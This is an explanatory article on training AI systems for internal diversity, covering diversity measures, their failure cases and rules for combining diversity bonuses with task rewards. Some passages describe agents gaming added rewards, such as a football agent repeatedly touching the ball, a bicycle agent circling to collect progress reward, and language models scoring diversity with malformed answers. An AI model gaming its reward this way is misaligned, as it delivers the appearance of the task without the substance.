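# Training AI systems for internal diversity: how it is measured and how the measures fail

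## What it means to train a system for diversity

Internal diversity is difference among the parts, strategies or possible outputs of a single AI system. Ordinary training rewards a system for doing well on a task, but not for this kind of difference. To train for diversity, designers choose a number that rises as the parts or outputs become less alike, and train the system to raise that number while it learns the task. The oldest work on this idea concerns ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions a designer combines into one. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes ensemble diversity as a problem that has been open for over 30 years. Researchers now also apply the idea to game-playing agents and the language models behind chatbots.

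### Losses, rewards and added terms

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes, and in the process the network learns patterns, called features, that nobody programmed in. An image model, for example, might learn features for edges in its early layers and for faces in its deeper ones.

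The task loss is the number that measures the mistakes. For a classifier it is low when the network gives high probability to the correct labels. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. The gradient is the direction in which a change of weights raises the loss fastest, so each step goes the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_old − α ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and α for the size of the step.

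Reinforcement learning suits problems where nobody can supply the right answer at every step. An agent acts, its surroundings respond, and the agent receives rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding a policy, a rule for choosing the agent's next action, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Developers also train language models this way, rewarding answers they want and penalising those they don't.

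An auxiliary objective is anything that designers add to training beyond the task loss or task reward. In its simplest form, for diversity, it looks like this:

total loss = task loss − λ × diversity

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much task performance the designer will give up for a given gain in diversity. The diversity term has a minus sign because training lowers the total, so the term must shrink the total as diversity rises. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, training raises the reward, so the designer adds the weighted diversity to it.

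*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) tested a term of this kind on ensembles that learn from several human annotators, switching its weight between 0 and 1. With a single base loss, the effects were modest and sometimes mixed. The largest gain came with two base losses combined, on a dataset with six annotators and very unbalanced labels. So the term can help, but it does not help reliably even in a simple setting.

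An added term, including one for diversity, can also change what the system learns to do. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for contact with the ball. The agent might learn to repeatedly touch and release the ball and never try to win.

### Diversity of what?

"Diversity" names no quantity until someone says which things should differ, and in what respect. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that the word has meaning only relative to a context, and points out that a language model can use a wide vocabulary and still convey much the same meaning every time. The things under comparison are the units of diversity. Six are common:

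- Ensemble members, each a whole model. They differ when they give different predictions for the same input.
- Hidden features, the patterns to which units inside one network respond.
- Experts, the sub-networks of a mixture of experts, in which a component called a router sends each input to only a few of them.
- Actions, the options open to an agent at one moment. A policy is diverse in this sense when it spreads its probability over many of them.
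- Behaviours, which are whole courses of action, such as different routes through a maze.
- Outputs for one input, such as several answers that one language model gives to the same prompt.

Outputs count as internal only because they show what one model can produce. They have to be compared on the same prompt, since answers to different prompts will differ anyway. The training method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) scores each answer on how much it differs from the model's other answers to the same prompt.

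A system that is diverse in one unit, such as hidden features, may not be diverse in another, such as predictions. For example, one network might sort pictures of objects by colour and another by shape. Their hidden features differ, but if every red object in the data is a square and every blue one is a circle, the two networks make identical predictions on that data.

### Why the task loss may not be enough

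The task loss also gives the colour network and the shape network the same score, because it compares each prediction with the correct label and has no term for how the network reached it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets their starting weights and other random choices, scored similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests with unusual inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification as the number of ways to fit the training data that lead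 to different predictions on other data.

Training the same network several times from different random starts sometimes produces a varied set, but the networks can also all come to rely on the same cue. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple objects in which cues such as colour, shape and size always varied together, so that any one of them was enough for a perfect score. They then tested the networks on images in which the cues no longer varied together. Three quite different kinds of network all relied most on colour, and two of them used almost nothing else. The ranking of cues held across ten random starts. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, ahead of gender and age.

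Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, report an even more extreme pattern on artificial datasets they designed. Their networks relied entirely on the simplest predictive feature and ignored the complex ones, in some cases even when the simple feature was less accurate. Ordinary ensembles did not fix this. The researchers only conjecture that the result holds more widely, but it suggests why repeated training can produce less diversity than hoped. Changing the random seed changes the details of a network, but if one feature is much easier to learn, nearly every run will still rely on it.

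What "easier" means is partly a matter of description length. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it chose the solution with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = bits to describe the model + N × average extra bits per label

N is the number of training examples, and the extra bits measure how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible. A simple, rougher rule gives the lowest total when there are few examples, but as N grows, a more complex rule can give a lower total because it predicts more accurately. Experiments on a variant of a coloured-digits task followed the predicted order. The formula also applies to Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, in which two cues predict equally well. The second term is then the same for both, so the formula favours the simpler cue however large N becomes.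 Researchers disagree about whether the preference for simplicity comes from gradient descent. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that traces it to the way networks are built, since networks with random weights already show it.

A shortcut is an easy solution that works on the training data but fails once conditions change. Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020), in *Goodhart's law, diversity and a series of seemingly unrelated toy problems*, give the example of a network that recognises sheep by the green background and fails on a sheep at the beach. Shortcuts still occur, as in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), where the ordinary image models often attended to hair colour or background.

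The same group had proposed avoiding shortcuts by changing the search while leaving the task loss unchanged. Their method, *Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020), starts at a saddle point, where the loss has zero gradient but some directions lead down. Gradient descent started nearby turns towards the direction that curves down most sharply. Ridge Rider instead computes several perpendicular directions of downward curvature (eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives) and sends a separate copy of the network along each. It updates the direction after every step and branches again when a path ends. In a small tree-shaped decision game with rewards at the ends of some branches, Ridge Rider often found over 90% of the rewarding solutions, while gradient descent found at most half.

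In their coloured-digits test of the shortcut problem, a network must classify a handwritten digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that identifies every digit correctly scores only 75%. They then coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set.

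| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.8% |
| Ridge Rider | 65.5% | 58.4% |
| Best causal method in the comparison | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Reading the digit perfectly | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary classifier had learned the colour. Ridge Rider mostly avoided this, though it did less well than a method designed to find causes that hold across datasets. The result is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks, because the test used a version of Ridge Rider adapted to follow a direction common to the two training sets, rather than gathering many solutions and comparing them. Ordinary training lost the information about what the sets had in common by pooling them. The tree game is a clearer test of whether the search finds different solutions.

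In the coloured-digits task, colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so the task loss favours colour. D'Amour and colleagues call such cases structural and distinguish them from underspecified ones. The distinction affects how large the auxiliary objective's weight λ must be. When two solutions have equal task loss, even a small λ can in principle make a system that contains both score better than one that contains only the easier solution. When the loss favours the shortcut, λ must be large enough to outweigh the drop in training accuracy. Here, accuracy falls from about 87% to at most 75% for any part of the system that switches from colour to the digit.

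*Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (2021), a follow-up to Ridge Rider, notes that computing all the directions often takes too much computation to be practical, though approximations can recover some of them. Adding a diversity term to the training objective avoids that computation but requires a numerical measure of diversity.

### A property, a number and a pressure

Training a system for diversity takes three steps. The designer decides what property the system should have, chooses a number to stand for it, and trains the system to optimize that number. For example, the desired property might be that the members of an ensemble make different mistakes, and the number might be the share of inputs on which two members disagree. The designer then subtracts that share, multiplied by a weight λ, from the task loss. In practice, the designer uses a smooth version of the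 share, because gradient descent requires a differentiable loss.

Things can go wrong between any two of these steps. The number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property, and it also rises when one member gets worse and disagrees with a partner that is right. Training to raise the number can then weaken any link between it and the property, a tendency usually called Goodhart's law.

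Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators had presented them as more diverse, and found that only 52.9% came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data. Drawing on measurement theory from the social sciences, they recommend defining the concept, turning it into something observable, and then checking that the measure is reliable and captures what it should. A dataset doesn't change while someone measures it, but a network trained to raise a diversity score changes in whatever way raises that score, so a check made before training may no longer hold afterwards.

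### What the diversity is for

A proxy can be judged only against a purpose, and people want internal diversity for at least four.

One goal is to reduce shared errors. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the vote stays at 80%. Existing language models are much closer to erring together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that more accurate models agree more in their errors, so better models may not solve the problem. Both studies compared separately built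 models that had not been trained to differ.

Another reason to train for diversity is exploration. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find a better one. Murphy describes a bonus, added to the regular reward, that is large for actions the agent has rarely tried in a given situation. The agent varies its actions to gather information and can stop varying them once it has enough.

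With language models, the aim is often varied output for its own sake. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that single models repeated themselves and that different models gave strikingly similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that the study used too easy a baseline, responses to unrelated prompts, and argues that much of the measured similarity is just what answers to the same prompt have in common. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and the paper leaves open whether the hivemind is real. Diversity is useful only when it serves a purpose, which here is to give users several good answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that a model trained only for diversity can score well with irrelevant, malformed or superficially different answers.

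Another reason to train for diversity is to make a system cautious when its input is ambiguous. Shah and colleagues argue that a network should be confident only when all the predictive features agree, and they found networks that stayed confident even when several complex features contradicted the simple one. An ensemble with one member that relies on backgrounds and another that relies on shapes would disagree about the sheep on the beach, and the system could use that disagreement as a signal to ask a person. For this purpose, the members should agree on ordinary sheep in ordinary fields, because disagreeing there too would raise the ensemble's raw disagreement score but make it less useful as a warning.

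## Measures of diversity and what each one ignores

A set of items can be diverse in several ways, and most measures in use capture only some of them. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three components, following earlier work that drew on ecology and economics. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Ten answers that each recommend a different French seaside town have high variety and perfect balance but little disparity.

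### Entropy and the effective number of types

The simplest measures need only a list of types and the share of items that belong to each. If p_i is the share of type i, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Entropy (H) is zero when all items are of one type and reaches its maximum, ln S, when S types are equally common. The scale is hard to read because doubling the number of equally common types always adds 0.69, whether from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. The exponential, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it is the effective number of types, meaning the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy.

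exp(H) belongs to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the general formula:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q controls how much rare types count. At q = 0 the formula gives the number of types present, however rare they are. It is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is exp(H). At q = 2 it gives 1/Σp_i², where Σp_i² is the chance that two random draws are of the same type, so common types largely determine the result. For shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, the formula gives 3 at q = 0, 1.4 in the limit at q = 1, and 1.2 at q = 2.

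Hill numbers have two convenient properties that plain entropy lacks, both listed in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020). A collection of n equally common types scores n. If n collections of equal size have no types in common, but their types occur in the same proportions, the combined collection scores n times as much as one of them.

All these numbers ignore how similar the types are. A policy also has an entropy, with p_i as the probability of each action, and designers often add this entropy to the agent's reward. A driving agent that splits its probability evenly between steering 10 and 11 degrees to the left has an effective number of 2, the same as an agent that splits it evenly between left and right. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) makes this criticism of Hill numbers, and adds that they require knowing the shares of the types in advance.

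### Average distance

To take account of similarity, researchers usually turn each item into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of similar items. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. One minus the cosine then serves as the distance d between two items. The mean pairwise distance of n items is

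mean distance = 2/(n(n−1)) × Σ d_ij, summed over all pairs i < j

The average distance between pairs of items is the most common embedding-based measure of text diversity, according to Su and colleagues, who advise against it. Its flaw is that the average rises when items move to the extremes, even if they pile up there. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Stacking four points in each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible value. Spreading the points in an even grid lowers it to 0.71.

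Two sets of four vectors, all of length 1, show the same thing. Set A contains two copies of one vector and two copies of its exact opposite. Set B contains four vectors at right angles to one another. In A, two of the six pairs are duplicates at cosine distance 0 and the other four are at distance 2, so the mean is 8/6, or 1.33. In B, every pair is at distance 1, so the mean is only 1.00, even though B has four different items and A has two.

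Other summaries of the distances have other problems. The smallest distance in the set is zero if there is even one duplicate, however varied the rest are. The average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour is less sensitive to a single duplicate, and it ranks B above A, but it is zero whenever every item has an exact duplicate. Mironov and Prokhorenkova point out that 15 points stacked in one corner and a single point elsewhere would therefore score higher than eight well-spread pairs of identical points.

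### The determinant as a volume

Put the cosines between all pairs of items into a square table, or matrix, with ones on the diagonal. The determinant of this matrix is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the items' vectors. For two vectors of length 1 the box is a flat parallelogram, and

determinant = 1 − cos²

The determinant is 1 for vectors at right angles and 0 for identical ones. With more than two vectors, it is also 0 if any vector is a combination of the others, because the box is then flat. Set A scores 0 and set B scores 1, the reverse of their ranking by mean distance. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) say they prefer the determinant because tight clusters flatten the box, however far apart the clusters are.

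However, a single duplicate brings the measure to zero, so it cannot rank two sets that both contain duplicates. It is also zero whenever there are more items than dimensions in the embedding. It treats opposites like duplicates, since a cosine of −1 has the same square as a cosine of 1. Set A would therefore score 0 even with only one vector from each side.

The determinant can even rise when two items become more alike. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, the third of three items has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 with the other two. Raising the similarity between those two from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312. If their similarity were about −0.15, all three vectors would lie in one plane, with the third between the other two, and the box would have no volume. As the first two move closer together from there, the third moves further out of their plane, and the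 volume grows until their similarity reaches 0.42.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng tried to combine the effective number with similarity in *The Vendi Score* (2022). Their method starts from a matrix of similarities, again with ones on the diagonal, and divides it by the number of items n. The eigenvalues λ_i of the result are numbers that add up to 1. Roughly, each gives the share of the items' variation that lies along one of several perpendicular directions. The score treats these shares like the shares of types:

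Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The Vendi Score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. If items are either identical or completely dissimilar, the score equals exp(H). Unlike the determinant, it does not drop to zero when there are duplicates, as *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) notes.

With cosine similarity, set B scores 4, but set A scores only 1, as if all its items were identical. Set A's four vectors lie on one line, and the eigenvalues are the same whichever way each vector points along it. A designer who regards opposites as different can instead use (1 + cosine)/2 as the similarity, which is 0 for opposites. A then scores 2, as intended, but B falls to 2.9 because vectors at right angles now count as half similar.

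| Measure | Set A: two opposite pairs of duplicates | Set B: four orthogonal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number, exact duplicates as one type | 2 | 4 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 0 | 1 |
| Determinant | 0 | 1 |
| Vendi score, cosine | 1 | 4 |
| Vendi score, (1 + cosine)/2 | 2 | 2.9 |

The same quirk explains a counterexample from Mironov and Prokhorenkova. They take three points on a circle, use the cosine as similarity, and move one of the outer points further from the other two. The Vendi score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. The outer two points were already more than a right angle apart, so moving them further apart brings them closer to being opposites, which the score counts as the same.

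### Counting phrases and counting meanings

For text there is a cheaper option that needs no embedding. Distinct-n is the number of different sequences of n words in a set of answers, divided by the total number of such sequences. (Self-BLEU, a relative, scores how many word sequences each answer shares with the others, so a low value means more diversity.)

Distinct-n measures only variation in wording. "The film was dull" and "The movie was boring" mean nearly the same thing, but they get the maximum distinct-2 score of 1 because they share no two-word sequence. "The film was good" and "The film was bad" score only 0.67, although they express opposite opinions.

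Distinct-n seems to be a decent measure of randomness in wording but a mediocre one of difference in content. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports scores on a benchmark by Tevet and Berant. In one part, crowd workers wrote five different continuations of a text and then paraphrased one of them five times. A measure should score the continuations as more diverse than the paraphrases. With the best possible cut-off, distinct-n sorted about 74% of the sets correctly, against 83% to 90% for a measure based on sentence embeddings. The ranking reversed in another part, where a language model generated the sets at different temperatures (a setting that makes its choice of words more or less random). There, distinct-n tracked the temperature better than the embedding-based measure did.

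A more direct measure groups answers that say essentially the same thing and counts the groups, so paraphrases don't raise the count. NoveltyBench, a test of language models' variety, does this with a trained classifier that judges whether two answers are equivalent. The count ignores balance, since a group with one answer counts as much as a group with ninety, and it ignores disparity, since it doesn't measure how different two groups are. The classifier's mistakes also affect the count, and Khoriaty and colleagues put the accuracy of NoveltyBench's classifier at 79%.

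Grouping items by distance instead of by classifier requires a threshold, t. One such measure is the largest number of items in a set that are all more than t apart. Mironov and Prokhorenkova observe that if t is too large, every set scores 1, and if it is too small, every set scores its number of distinct items. A count also changes only in jumps, which makes it awkward to optimise.

### Which measures have which properties

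Three requirements for a diversity measure seem reasonable. A copy of an item already in the set should add nothing. Two similar items should add less than two dissimilar ones. The scale of the embeddings should not matter, so that a set does not appear more diverse because the embedding model produces vectors twice as long.

| Measure | Adding an exact copy | Degree of similarity | Doubling every vector's length |
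|---|---|---|---|
| Number of types | No change | Ignored | No vectors |
| exp(H) | Usually changes | Ignored | No vectors |
| Mean pairwise distance | Usually changes | Counts | No change with cosine; doubles with straight-line distance |
| Determinant | Falls to 0 | Counts | No change with cosine; grows 4ⁿ-fold with dot products |
| Vendi score | Usually changes | Counts | No change with cosine |
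| Distinct-n | Falls | Only shared wording | No vectors |
| Number of meanings | No change | Same or different only | Depends on how the grouping works |

No row meets all three demands. The measures that disregard copies also disregard degrees of similarity.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove a related result using stricter requirements. For a fixed number of items, they require that increasing a distance always raises the score, that replacing a duplicate with something new always raises it, and that the score changes continuously. None of the 14 existing measures they checked meets all three requirements. Mean pairwise distance fails only the duplicate requirement, while the determinant and the Vendi score also fail the distance requirement.

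They also constructed two measures that have all three. For each group size k from 2 to n, one of them takes the largest product of pairwise distances within any group of k items, then adds up these products. It gives set A a score of 2 and set B a score of 3. Computing it is impractical for large collections because the work can grow very quickly with the number of items. It is easy to compute for four answers to a prompt, so this limit matters less for internal diversity than for large datasets.

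Their first requirement conflicts with the demand about scale. If every distance doubles, the score must rise to meet the first requirement but stay the same to meet the demand about scale. The usual solution is to give all vectors the same length before measuring distances.

Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on data whose diversity they controlled. They built collections of 10,000 items that differed in only one component of diversity (variety, balance or disparity) and checked whether each measure put them in the right order. Some collections were made of artificial points and others of sentences from Wikipedia. Mean pairwise distance did about half as well on the sentences as on the artificial points. No measure was perfect, and none responded to only one component.

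Graph entropy did best overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order on the sentences, against 0.77 for the Vendi score. Graph entropy takes each item's distances to all the others, divides them by their sum, and computes the entropy of the resulting shares. Because of this division, four nearly identical answers that are all equally far apart get the same score as four orthogonal ones. The benchmark would not reveal this, because it never shrinks all the distances in a collection at once.

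The benchmark is also a poor guide to how the determinant behaves in training. With 10,000 sentences in 384 dimensions, the determinant is always zero, so Su and colleagues had to add a small constant to the diagonal to get a usable number. Chen and colleagues compare only four answers at a time, so that problem doesn't arise.

### A test with city recommendations

Chen and colleagues tested two of these measures in a small training experiment. They asked a language model to recommend a city to visit and give a short reason. One version was trained only on a reward for good answers. Another also received a bonus for the mean pairwise distance among its answers, and a third received a bonus based on the determinant. They sampled 100 answers from each version and published how often each city came up. The effective numbers below are calculated from those frequencies.

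| Training | Most frequent cities | Cities named (q = 0) | Effective number (q = 1) | Effective number (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| With pairwise-distance bonus | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| With determinant bonus | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 11 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Both bonuses increased diversity, and the determinant bonus helped more than the pairwise one, but how much more depends on the order q. The determinant version is almost three times as diverse as the pairwise version by the number of cities named (q = 0), but only 1.3 times as diverse at q = 2. Seven of the determinant version's eleven cities came up just once, and another hundred samples would probably include a somewhat different seven.

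With the pairwise bonus, two cities made up 85 of the 100 answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the flaw in the average, which can be large even when the answers form only two distant clusters. That is plausible, but the frequencies alone don't establish it because they don't measure how far apart the answers were in the embedding. The comparison also uses only one trained model per method.

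The bonus in the third version was not the plain determinant either. Its logarithm plunges towards minus infinity as answers become alike, which made training unstable, so Chen and colleagues used

bonus = ln det(L + I)

where L is the matrix of similarities and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Under this formula set B scores 2.77 and set A scores 1.61. Four identical answers also score 1.61. Duplicates still cost something, but they no longer wipe out the whole score. (In their other experiments the method generally raised diversity on standard writing and reasoning tasks too.)

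### What counts as the same

The effective numbers in the table count each city as a type. If each country counts as a type instead, they become 1.1, 1.7 and 4.1. The pairwise version loses nearly half of its apparent diversity, while the determinant version loses little. The pairwise version loses more because two of its cities, New Orleans and Asheville, are both in the United States. Neither grouping is correct for every traveller, since someone who has already settled on the United States would care about the cities, but someone still choosing a continent would not.

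Every measure depends on a choice of this kind. Hill numbers depend on the list of types, cluster counts on the classifier or the threshold, and distinct-n on the decision to compare words. In measures that use distances, the choice is built into the embedding, where it is harder to see. The embedding in the city experiment represented the whole answer, including the reason, so a model that always recommended Tokyo, but for eleven different reasons, could have earned some of the bonus.

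Su and colleagues show how much these measures depend on the embedding. When they replaced an embedding of meaning with one built to capture writing style, the measures could no longer detect differences in topic. Results also varied among three embeddings of meaning. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both balance and variety with one, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with the third. Chen and colleagues found that their training worked about equally well with several embedding models. But those were all general-purpose text embeddings, so the finding is little evidence about tasks where the relevant differences are ones such models represent badly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on the embedding and suggest measures that adapt to the task.

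### Telling variation from noise

Random strings of letters would score well on most of these measures because they share almost no word sequences, no two of them are equivalent, and each counts as its own type. The formulas don't separate useful variation from garbage, so information about quality has to come from somewhere else. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* extends the Vendi score with a separate quality score for each item, which works if someone can supply those scores.

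Khoriaty and colleagues propose to get the information from a language model's own probabilities. Their measure needs a base model, meaning one without further training to act as an assistant. The base model reads a set of n answers one after another, and at each point it gives a probability for the text that comes next. The less probable an answer, the greater its surprise, which the measure expresses in bits per byte of text. If the answers repeat one another, the later ones become easy to predict. The surprise of the last answer given all the earlier ones, averaged over many random orders, is a_n. Noise would make a_n very high, so they multiply it by a coherence term C:

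score = C × a_n, where C = 2^(−h)

Here h is the average surprise of the answers when the model reads each one after only the prompt. Fluent text has a low h and a C of about one half, while random characters have a C close to zero.

With the larger of two base models, the measure correctly scored random characters (0.05) and paraphrases of one answer (0.09) below coherent answers of several different kinds (0.19). But with the same model, answers of several kinds with their words scrambled scored 0.29, higher than the coherent ones. A mixture of coherent and incoherent answers scored highest with both models.

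The formula helps explain this. If the answers are unrelated, reading the others does not help the model, so a_n is about equal to h and the score is about h × 2^(−h). This peaks when h is 1.44 bits per byte. For the coherent answers in these tests, h was only about 0.8 to 1.1, so making unrelated answers somewhat less plausible would raise their score. Khoriaty and colleagues mention a steeper penalty, using a higher power of C, as a possible remedy but have not tested it.

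On the human-written sets from Tevet and Berant's benchmark, the measure sorted 85% correctly in its best case, compared with 90% for sentence embeddings, and it did worse than them in all nine comparisons. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how it performed on that benchmark, so these results may overstate its accuracy. A later check with the formula fixed was more encouraging. The score fell at each stage as an open language model was trained from base model to finished assistant, in line with other measures. The score still depends on which base model is used to compute it and on how many answers are included. It also doesn't account for correctness, so ten fluent answers to a mathematics problem, each wrong in a different way, could score very well.

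## Ways to combine a diversity measure with the task objective

A diversity measure that ignores correctness can still be useful in training if the rule that combines it with the task reward accounts for correctness. A designer chooses this rule separately from the measure, and can add the diversity score to the reward, multiply the two, or reward diversity only under certain conditions. The same score will encourage quite different behaviour depending on the rule.

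Suppose each answer to a prompt has a quality score q and a diversity score d, both between 0 and 1, where d measures how much the answer differs from the model's other answers to that prompt. The main rules are:

| Rule | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | q + λd |
| Product | q × d |
| Gate | q + λd if q is at least τ, otherwise q |
| Cap | q + λ × (d or σ, whichever is smaller) |
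| Constraint | q, with diversity held at a set level |

As before, λ is the weight on diversity. The threshold τ (tau) is the lowest quality that earns a bonus, and σ (sigma) is the highest diversity score that counts.

### Three answers under a sum, a product and a gate

In this example, each of three answers to a maths problem has a quality of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The gate has a threshold of 0.5.

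| Answer | q | d | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 2 | Product | Gate, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Correct and unusual | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Wrong and unusual | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

Every rule ranks the correct and unusual answer first. But with λ = 2, the weighted sum ranks the wrong answer above the correct and plain one. This happens whenever λ is above about 1.43, so the designer has to know the scale of both scores to choose a safe weight. That is easy when quality is either 0 or 1, but harder when it comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, because the model's scores can have almost any range.

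*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* multiplies the two scores, partly because a product needs no weight. A sum did nearly as well in the same paper once the researchers had put both scores on a common scale. Under the product, a wrong answer gets nothing, however unusual it is, but a correct and plain answer gets only 0.2. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes answers more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The three rewards average 0.33 under the product, so training makes the correct and plain answer less likely. Under the gate, the average is 0.83 and the same answer becomes more likely.

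Multiplying quality by diversity also protects quality less well when quality is scored on a scale rather than as pass or fail. A mediocre essay with quality 0.5 and diversity 0.9 scores 0.45, more than twice the 0.2 of an excellent but conventional essay with quality 1 and diversity 0.2. If a reward model gives negative scores, multiplying by diversity punishes an unusual bad answer more than an equally bad common one.

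A gate partly avoids both problems. *Forty Shades of Blue* sets a separate quality threshold for each prompt, and answers below it get feedback on their quality but no credit for diversity. The method also subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting, which are easy ways to make an answer look different. Above the threshold, a model can still trade quality for diversity. With a threshold of 0.6 and λ = 1, for example, an answer with a quality of 0.61 and a diversity of 0.9 scores 1.51, while the excellent but ordinary essay scores only 1.2.

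### Caps, and small bonuses with large effects

A cap, σ, limits how much an answer can gain by being unusual, so there is no reward for being more unusual than σ. With λ = 2 and σ = 0.4, the correct and plain answer scores 1.4, the correct and unusual one scores 1.8, and the wrong one scores 0.8. When quality is either 0 or 1, no wrong answer can outscore a correct one as long as λσ is below 1.

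A cap or a small weight doesn't help much when all the answers to a prompt are wrong. Their rewards then differ only because of diversity, so a weighted sum favors the more unusual wrong answers. The standard form of GRPO makes this worse because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose three wrong answers have diversity scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. With a weight of λ = 0.1, their rewards are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.09, but GRPO turns these into −1.40, 0.54 and 0.86. With λ = 2 the results would be the same, because λ cancels in the division.

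A product or a gate gives all three wrong answers the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. In a group of correct answers, a gate gives the bonus to all of them, and λ cancels again. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* leaves out the division for a related reason. Dividing magnifies tiny and possibly meaningless differences between a noisy reward model's scores. Leaving it out improved both quality and variety in the paper's writing tests, but made little difference in maths, where the correctness reward has no noise.

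### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The rules so far can all change which policy is best. That is fine if diversity is part of the goal. But if a designer wants diversity only to make an agent explore, the ideal bonus would help the agent learn without changing which policy is best.

A well-known failure involved a bonus for progress rather than diversity. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, with extra reward for progress towards the goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect that reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal, as Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

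Circling can earn points if the agent gains one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing when it moves away. A lap that takes it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10 points, and the agent can ride any number of laps. The obvious fix is to subtract points when it moves away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for places closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from one state to the next is

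bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, a reward two steps later γ² times, and so on. Over three steps, from state s₀ to state s₃, the discounted bonuses are:

- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
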